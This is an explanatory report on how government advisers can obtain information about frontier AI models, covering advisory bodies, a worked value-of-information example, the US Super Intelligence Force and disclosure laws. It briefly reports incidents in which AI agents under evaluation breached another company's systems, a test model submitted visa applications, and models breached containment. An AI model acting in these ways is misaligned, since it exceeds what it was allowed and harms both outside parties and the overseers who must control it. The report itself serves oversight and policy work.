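# What information government advisers need to assess frontier AI capabilities and risks

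## Who advises governments on frontier AI, and why they lack information

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, whereas a narrow system such as AlphaGo only plays the board game Go. In 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". As the technology improves, a frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. Frontier AI also includes models that a company has built and uses itself but does not sell, and outsiders know least about those.

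Few organisations can build frontier AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 scientists, reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of the total. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and American and Chinese companies make almost all frontier models. Most ministers, presidents and legislators who make decisions about the technology cannot examine it themselves. They rely on advisers, who get much of their information from the companies that build the models.

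### From training to release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages. The developer first gathers and cleans data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in the data. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until it is satisfied with the scores. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is the system that OpenAI built around the GPT-5 model. In the fifth stage, the developer deploys the system inside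 the company or to customers. After that, it monitors how people use the system and updates it.

A developer can keep a model's weights and sell access over the internet, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download and run. Any government with enough staff and chips can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as it likes, but nobody, including the developer, can see how people use the copies.

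Before a company releases a new model, government advisers who rely on public evidence can only judge the previous generation. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The same study asked researchers what companies would do with models good enough to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release, though these are guesses from a small group. One participant gave a commercial reason for holding a model back. It is expensive to run, and rivals could train their own models on its answers, so the company can instead use it to train cheaper models and sell those.

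Anyone who asks a company about internal deployment has to word the question carefully. Some researchers count a model as internally deployed only if the developer alone has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and instead defines internal deployment by the work the model does: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model sold to the public that also runs part of its developer's training pipeline is internally deployed only under the second definition. So a company could truthfully deny having any secret models while a model it sells to the public does much of its research, with permissions that no customer gets.

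### Why governments know less than developers

Governments lack information about frontier AI partly for historical reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, so it had direct knowledge of them. Private companies developed frontier AI, and they still hold the critical information.

In most places, legal duties have also applied to products on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, where a pharmaceutical company must give the US Food and Drug Administration its trial protocols and results before and during testing, when the risks are least well understood. Regulators get no comparable signal when a developer uses an AI model internally. Some disclosures are mandatory, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found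 that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods. The panel also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the field, so they might struggle to use the information even if they received all of it.

Developers may also lack information about their own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may test internal systems less thoroughly than released ones and run them with fewer safety constraints, though the paper calls this speculative because outside evidence is lacking. If this is right, companies will discover some faults only when something breaks, and disclosure rules cannot give advisers measurements that companies never took.

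Governments also hold useful information, including intelligence about foreign attempts to steal model weights and classified data on chemical and biological weapons that a company could not lawfully assemble for a test. An adviser can sometimes learn more by combining this with what the companies know than by demanding another document from them.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but if governments wait for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened. Advisers cannot resolve this dilemma, but they can at most shorten the delay between something happening at a developer and the government knowing about it.

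### The 2021 proposal that governments measure AI themselves

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued for public measurement of AI before most governments had any AI testing staff. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They thought the usual method of calling experts together after each surprise was too slow and ad hoc. Instead, they wanted governments to collect information that reduces uncertainty about a defined question (measurement) and to repeat the same measurement so that changes show up (monitoring).

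Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials test AI products on the market for bias and other faults, follow research through publication counts and scores on standard tests, and track who held the chips, data and talent. The testing had a precedent in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred facial-recognition systems and found that many performed unevenly across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark allowed for contractors but wanted the core of the work done inside government, so that officials would set the questions and the state would develop staff able to answer them.

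They also predicted that if governments declined, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful products, surprises would push legislators into passing hurried and badly informed laws, and private funders would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests. These predictions are hard to assess because some governments did take the advice, at least in part. The widening information gap they forecast looks much like the one the UN panel described five years later.

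A footnote in the proposal limited governments to examining commercially available systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer gets. That limit was reasonable when companies published much of their research and the worrying systems were on sale, but it would prevent governments from examining a model that customers cannot buy.

### The advisers, by what each can see

Technical institutes have more direct access to frontier models than any other kind of adviser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to CSET, CAISI and the US national laboratories use classified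 datasets to assess chemical and biological risks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. But an institute tests the version the developer provides, which may not be the most capable one the developer has.

Intelligence agencies focus mostly on foreign activity. They can learn what a foreign laboratory is building or who is trying to break into a domestic one, and they have long experience of keeping secrets from hostile states. They are less able to find out what a domestic company has built, partly because the law in most democracies restricts spying on domestic firms. Outside scientists also can't check the technical reasoning in agencies' reports when publication would expose a source.

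Legislative research services, such as the Congressional Research Service in Washington and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London, work mainly from published documents, hearings and interviews, and see less than other advisers. But members of rival parties trust them, and they know from practice what existing law provides.

Scientific advisory councils bring in outside experts, but some of these councils have no more information than the public does. The European Group on Ethics gathers knowledge and then makes policy recommendations, either at the European Commission's request or on its own initiative. Its latest advice on AI is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026).

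The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel is closer to enforcement. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed its 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. They have signed confidentiality declarations. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against makers of general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves AI. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the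 companies had changed since. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are binding and that a misleading answer can bring a fine. Few scientific advisers have legal force behind their questions. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still settling the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

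Of the bodies that advise governments, international panels have the least access to secret information but advise the most governments. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and it does not recommend policies. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies last only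 if they keep political legitimacy and scientific independence in balance. For states with no testing institute, the panel may be the best available source of technical advice.

The *International AI Safety Report* does a similar job with over 100 experts, a narrower focus on frontier risks and a secretariat based partly at AISI. Advisers should be careful about treating agreement among these three bodies as independent confirmation. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, and several other contributors to the report sit on one panel or the other. All three bodies also draw on much of the same published research, so an error in that research would probably lead all of them to the same mistake.

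### Four kinds of briefing

A standing assessment describes the state of the field on a regular schedule, for many readers rather than for a particular decision. Examples include the international reports and AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing. These assessments age quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the length of tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace applies, the February figure was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 by December.

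A decision memo goes to one person who has to make a decision by a certain date, such as whether to ask a company to delay a release. It lists the options and the facts the decision depends on, and leaves out most of what a standing assessment contains. Few such memos become public.

Warnings start from an event or a change. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* announced a short brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief separated what the incident showed from what might follow in more capable systems. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassurance. The EU has given warnings legal standing by allowing its scientific panel to adopt "qualified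 alerts" about systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes. Intelligence agencies try to do part of the work in advance by listing the signs that would precede an event and watching for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this method, called indications and warning, to AI.

A legislative briefing has many readers who disagree with one another and will vote on a bill. It explains what the law already covers, what the bill would change and where experts disagree. It usually makes no recommendation, because members of every party have to be able to use it.

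The UK government's 2023 paper was a useful but limited early example of a standing assessment. Officials wrote it for the governments and companies attending the Bletchley Park summit, and eight outside experts commented on it. Its opening note said it was not a policy position. The paper described what frontier models could do, how they might improve and what risks they carried. It acknowledged that models might be more capable than tests had shown, and that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. It also said that it concentrated on the evidence for risks, so it is not a balanced verdict. Its account of AI agents, which often got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks, is now out of date.

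A minister who had to act would have needed more than that paper set out to give. A full briefing covers five subjects:

1. Capabilities: what the best models can do, including any that developers have not released.
2. Risks: who could come to harm, by what route, and which safeguards stand in the way.
3. Resources: the chips, electricity, money and skilled people that determine who can build the next model, and how soon.
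4. Foreign developments: what developers in other countries have built, how far ahead or behind they are, and what they may have copied or stolen.
5. Legal powers: what the government can already require, forbid or inspect without passing a new law.

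## Working out what the decision-maker must know

Few advisers have time to research all five subjects before a decision is due, and most decisions depend on a handful of facts. Starting with the decision works better than starting by gathering documents, which mostly turns up what companies and journalists have already published. The adviser names the decision and its date, lists the decision-maker's options, identifies which facts would change the choice between them, and ranks those facts by how useful they are and how hard they are to get.

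### From the decision to the questions

Suppose a developer tells a government that it will release a new model in six weeks. An adviser can answer the question "Should I ask the company on 1 March to postpone?", but could work on "How dangerous is this model?" indefinitely. Because the minister must decide by 1 March, even a good laboratory trial would be no use if it took four months.

The list of actions should include doing nothing, as well as measures short of a ban, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers at first, adding filters, or warning hospitals and power companies. If the government cannot legally order a delay, the minister can only ask for one, and the adviser needs to know how the company would respond. A government with no frontier developer of its own has a different list. It can't postpone a release in California, but it can keep the model out of its own ministries.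 It can also tell its banks to update their software before the release, so the release date may be more useful to it than any test score.

For each question they might investigate, advisers ask what the minister would do if the answer were yes and what the minister would do if it were no. If the action is the same, the question goes to the bottom of the list. Questions about a model's score in a mathematics contest usually end up there. It helps to ask the minister before any results come in, because someone who has already said "if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, I'll ask for a delay" will find that result harder to explain away. This step goes wrong when advisers guess the minister's answers, or keep a question high on the list because a specialist on the team finds it interesting.

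The last step is to rank the pieces of information by comparing their value with what it takes to get them. The value of information is how much learning it before a decision is expected to improve that decision. Getting it uses up money, staff time, the company's goodwill and days before the deadline. A phone call to confirm the release date uses almost none of these, so it comes before a three-week test, even if the test would improve the decision more.

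### A worked example

Suppose the government faces the release decision again, but can only allow the release or delay it. A delay costs 10 in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Releasing a dangerous model causes damage of 100. The units could be tens of millions of pounds. Assume that a delay always prevents the damage, and that the adviser puts the chance of danger at 8%.

The expected loss of an action is its average loss over many decisions of the same kind. Allowing the release has an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8, and delaying it results in a loss of 10 for certain. Without further information, the minister should allow the release.

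Now suppose that a testing institute offers a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The minister would delay any model that the test flags. It is easiest to follow what happens with a thousand such models, of which 80 are dangerous and 920 are safe:

- The test flags 64 of the dangerous models and 92 of the safe ones. Delaying those 156 costs 1,560.
- It misses 16 dangerous models, which go on to do 1,600 of damage.
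- The total is 3,160, or 3.16 per model.

Without the test the figure was 8, so the test is worth 4.84. If it costs less than that, the minister should pay for it.

Most of the flagged models in this example are safe (92 out of 156), but a flagged model still has a 41% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it therefore has an expected loss of 41, four times the loss from a delay. A minister who hears about all the false alarms might mistakenly conclude that the test is no good.

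The same test is worth nothing if the chance of danger is 0.5%. Of a thousand models, 5 are dangerous, and the test flags 4 of them along with about 100 safe ones. A flagged model has a 3.9% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it has an expected loss of 3.9, which is less than the loss of 10 from delaying it. The minister should therefore allow the release whatever the result. Delaying every flagged model would more than double the expected loss, from 0.5 to 1.1.

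| Chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 2 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 8% | Release | 8 | 3.16 | 4.84 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 20% | Delay | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 40% | Delay | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at 10%, where the minister is indifferent between the two actions. It still has some value between about 1.4% and 33%. Outside that range, no result would change the minister's choice.

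Advisers can also work out the most a test could be worth without knowing how accurate it is, which is useful because real tests seldom come with a measured catch rate. A perfect test would delay only the dangerous models. At an 8% chance of danger, it would reduce the expected loss from 8 to 0.8, so it is worth 7.2. At a 0.5% chance, it is worth 0.45. If a proposed study costs more than this maximum, the adviser can drop it without reading the methodology.

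Testing also takes time. Suppose the delay costing 10 lasts three months and the cost builds up evenly. Holding back the release for more than about six weeks for the test would then cost more than the test saves. An institute that can start testing before the company finishes the model avoids much of that cost.

### Where the method fails

The example treats 8% as a known number, but real advisers disagree widely about it. In September 2026 President Trump called the fear that AI could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told CBS News that such fears were overblown, although some caution was warranted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the dangers were real and urged the industry to slow down. There is no record of past catastrophes that could settle the disagreement.

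In the table, the test is worthless both to someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.5%, who would release the model whatever the result, and to someone who puts it at 40%, who would delay it whatever the result. By this method, then, gathering evidence is worthwhile only for people who are fairly unsure. The loudest people in the debate are often certain, but the decision-maker may not be. A minister who gives equal weight to an adviser at 0.5% and another at 8% should act on 4.25%, at which the test is worth 2.1, even though the first adviser would consider it worthless.

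A briefing that gives a single probability of danger, such as 8%, is less useful than one that gives a range. An adviser can tell the minister that the test is worth considering for anyone who thinks the chance of danger is between 1.4% and 33%. People who can't agree on a number can often still say whether their estimate falls within a range.

The size of the damage is just as open to dispute. In this example, the minister should delay an untested model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%, which is the loss from delay (10) divided by the damage (100). If the damage were 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Someone who thinks the worst case is human extinction will accept almost any delay, based on a damage estimate that nobody can check.

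Another weakness is that tests detect only the harms somebody thought to test for. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first case to reach a new White House task force on AI involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A ministry is unlikely to have had that on its list of dangers. Unlisted harms can change the decision. If there is a further 3% chance of an unforeseen harm that would also cause a loss of 100, the expected loss from releasing an untested model rises from 8 to 11, and delay becomes the better choice. The 3% is a guess, but leaving out unforeseen harms amounts to guessing zero. Incident reports and monitoring after release are the main ways to learn about such harms, and they are easy to undervalue because nobody can say in advance which question they will help answer.

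The method also assumes that decision-makers know their options, and many don't. Suppose the company could first release the model to a few thousand vetted customers, at a cost of 2, and that this would cut the damage from a dangerous model to 25. The expected loss of that option is 2 + 0.08 × 25 = 4, half the loss from an ordinary release. Telling the minister about it is therefore worth 4, even without a test. It also cuts the value of the test from 4.84 to 0.84, because the minister now has a decent option without it. An adviser who spent the six weeks arranging the test and never asked the company about a staged release would have done the wrong research.

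### When the evidence will not arrive in time

In the worked example, the minister can buy evidence before choosing. In practice, there is often no adequate test, and evidence arrives only as people use the technology. This creates the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. In the example's terms, a government that acts early may pay 10 unnecessarily, and one that waits may pay 100.

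What the decision-maker must know depends heavily on which mistake the government could undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier development. The paper lists 15 ways of losing that ability and rates four of them as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to allow inspections. It rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

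A government can find the huge clusters of chips needed to train a frontier model, but running the model afterwards takes only a few chips. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Training methods also keep improving, and Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A legal limit on training compute would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models with that capability.

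Barnett concludes that because nobody can tell when the point of no return will come, governments should act conservatively and preserve their options now, at what the paper calls relatively small cost. The distinction between reversible and irreversible steps is useful even to a reader who rejects that conclusion, but the cost estimate is weaker. The regime Barnett wants to keep possible includes restrictions on AI research and inspections of data centres, which a government might also find hard to undo. Advisers should ask how reversible both the policy and the harm are.

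People who want evidence before regulation have a reasonable case. Early rules can target harms that never appear and miss the ones that do. Large companies can afford to comply with them but small ones often can't, and legislatures rarely repeal them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It cites tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and sets out 15 goals for doing so, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

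Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for "evidence-based" policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), but they too argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They favoured incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults. So the two groups largely agree about what governments should do first. The remaining dispute is over what to do about a serious risk, and who should bear the burden of proof, while the evidence is still coming in.

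The worked example mostly supports the measures both sides support. Requiring a company to report incidents costs far less than delaying its product, and a government can drop the requirement later. But the example also suggests that evidence is worth collecting only if some result would change what the government does, a condition neither side stresses enough. A ministry that orders disclosures should write down beforehand what it would do if it found, say, three unreported security breaches. Otherwise it may appear to be acting while it spends years gathering reports that don't affect its decisions.

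### The US Super Intelligence Force

Real terms of reference can be far from this procedure, as a recent American case shows. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named with his administration's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that a few days earlier the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed a voluntary accord that commits them to internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

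The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This began a 120-day window that closes on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

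The charter is broader. Politico obtained a copy, which the Croatian broadcaster N1 described in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The Force must write a risk report that covers threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of overregulation. Its work extends to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. It must also review how AI companies notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the Force's term or hand its functions to another agency.

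The Super Intelligence Force has a deadline, but mostly for delivering recommendations. The clearest decision is whether the law should require companies to report incidents, which the charter proposes examining, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An adviser could build a useful briefing around that question, whereas a report on a subject such as "AI risk in cybersecurity" could be any length without helping anybody decide.

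**The available actions** are unclear. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* reports that the charter provides for recommending changes to legislation. But participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account that NDTV carried, and Trump has said that he will not hinder the industry. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, CNA reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's new role carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. If the President has already ruled out every action except enforcing existing law, a finding that models are more dangerous than expected would be worth little to him, for the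 same reason that the test was worth nothing at 0.5%.

The science advisers have three headings but, judging by the public accounts, no questions. They could write their own questions about the facts that would change the decision-maker's choice. The table gives one possible version for each heading.

| Area | A decision it could inform | A fact that could change that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Whether to ask developers to give water and power companies early access to new models | How long small utilities take to fix the flaws that a model finds |
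| Biosecurity and dual use | Whether to ask developers to limit some biology answers to vetted users | How much a model without safeguards improves a novice's success in the laboratory |
| Model control and accountability | Whether to make incident reporting a legal duty | What share of serious incidents companies reported promptly without one |

No public document ranks the three areas or gives the likelihood of any of the harms. CNA reported that Sacks will lead a risk study for the Force, presumably the same one. The omission matters more than usual under him because he has already said in public that the gravest fears are overblown. He may be right, but a study leader who starts with a very low probability of harm will see little value in expensive tests. The advisers could guard against this by stating the range of probabilities over which each recommendation holds.

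The three headings also leave out several subjects. Two of them are the security of open-weight models and dialogue between the United States and China, which Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted the Force to take up, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The advisers could fit open-weight models under biosecurity or model control. The gap on foreign developers is a problem for the Force's own reasoning, because Kupor argued against slowing down on the grounds that adversaries would continue anyway, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. How much a slowdown would disadvantage the United States depends on how far behind those adversaries are and how much they learn from American models, and nobody has asked the science advisers to assess either.

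Civil liberties and overregulation are in the charter but not among the three headings, though NDTV says the advisers will also evaluate "other concerns". The Force will pass findings on jobs to the Department of Labor. This division of work is sensible if the department has someone to receive them, but a President weighing the benefits and drawbacks of faster development would have to combine the separate findings himself.

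The Force has followed the procedure better than its terms of reference suggest in one respect, because it is trying to obtain evidence that the government lacks. Kupor said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, and was considering how to verify their safety claims independently. Michael is to design a system for early warnings from the companies, and Stan reported that the Force's leaders told the companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

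By 5 December, the 51st day of the 120, there was no sign of the science advisers' report. In the latest public news, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covered a 3 December meeting between the Force and companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Unless Wiles extends the deadline, the Force will then have 12 days to check whether the companies kept their promises and recommend whether to rely on them.

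## Getting information from AI developers

Developers can refuse many government requests. Advisers do better if they know which requests a company has to answer and ask for specific items as soon as each becomes available.

### What to ask for at each stage

Two papers supply most of the list below. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) covers the period before a model is finished. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers both current models and those in training. Three of its ten co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the demands come partly from inside the industry.

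| Stage | What to request | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Start and end dates | Testers can plan their work, and cyber agencies can help protect the run |
| | Expected compute, and the location, owner and size of the computing cluster | Shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold |
| | A description of the data, including any biological sequences | Sequence data may give a model dangerous biological skills |
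| | Predicted capabilities, and any risk threshold the model may reach | Officials can compare the prediction with the result |
| | Who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks | Officials can check later whether the testers got what the company promised |
| During training | How the company tests the unfinished model, and what result would make it stop | Capabilities can appear unexpectedly |
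| | Security around the weights | A thief gets the model without the developer's monitoring |
| Internal use | Which unreleased models staff use, for what work and with what permissions | Outsiders have no other way to learn about these models |
| | The latest assessment of risks from internal use | Shows whether the company has looked for them |
| Release | Full test results, with the underlying code and data | A summary can hide how hard the testers tried |
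| | A copy with reduced safeguards, for government testers | Shows what someone who got round the safeguards could do |
| After release | What people use the model for, and how much | Real uses can differ from the intended ones |
| | Incidents and near misses | Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt |
| | Safety procedures that failed or that staff skipped | Published policies describe only what should happen |

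Belfield builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. The words "as appropriate" give the companies wide discretion, but an adviser can still quote the commitment when requesting information. A government that isn't home to any of the companies has a weaker claim to it.

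The adviser can also check the answers from before training against one another, because dates, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Suppose a company reports a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the company instead reports 5 × 10^25, either the chips ran at 6% of full speed or they were used for something else for most of the 90 days. The lower figure would also put the model below the threshold of 10^26 operations in Californian and New York law, so the adviser should ask about the difference.

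### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

CAISI tests models under agreements that companies can leave at any time. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024 and that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in spring 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public never saw. Developers often send versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can look for skills such as automated hacking. This is some of the best technical evidence a government can get, but CAISI can't subpoena a company or delay a release. A developer that found something alarming could legally withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

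CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has stopped publishing its research, so advisers elsewhere in government need to ask for its results directly. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2023 pledge by some developers to give British officials "early or priority access" to models for safety research. An adviser should ask either institute which version of a model it tested, for how long, and whether the company refused any of its requests.

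President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. A developer approaches the government about a model under development.
2. Agencies assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, meaning a secret standard test.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
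4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer only two days, but the period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes industry pushback against that draft, including from David Sacks. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually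 good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework that companies would use. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The day before, 28 organisations, including groups as politically different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, had asked the President to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that Congress needed the framework to write legislation and that showing it only to the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of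 WH AI Framework*).

According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI plays a role in the administration's testing framework. But an adviser without a security clearance may be unable to find out whether a particular model has been through that framework. An adviser with clearance should ask the NSA whether the company submitted the model, how it scored and how many days the government had access to it.

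The voluntary accord of September 2026 may produce more documents. Each company's internal team and outside auditor will report to a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government that wants an audit report will therefore have to ask for it.

### Legal duties to disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework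 for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside testers were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

Some of the law's less prominent provisions are useful to advisers. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years, so an adviser can ask for that version. The law lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements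 are reasonable and made in good faith. On its face, this rule covers written answers to an adviser's questions, so advisers have good reason to get answers in writing.

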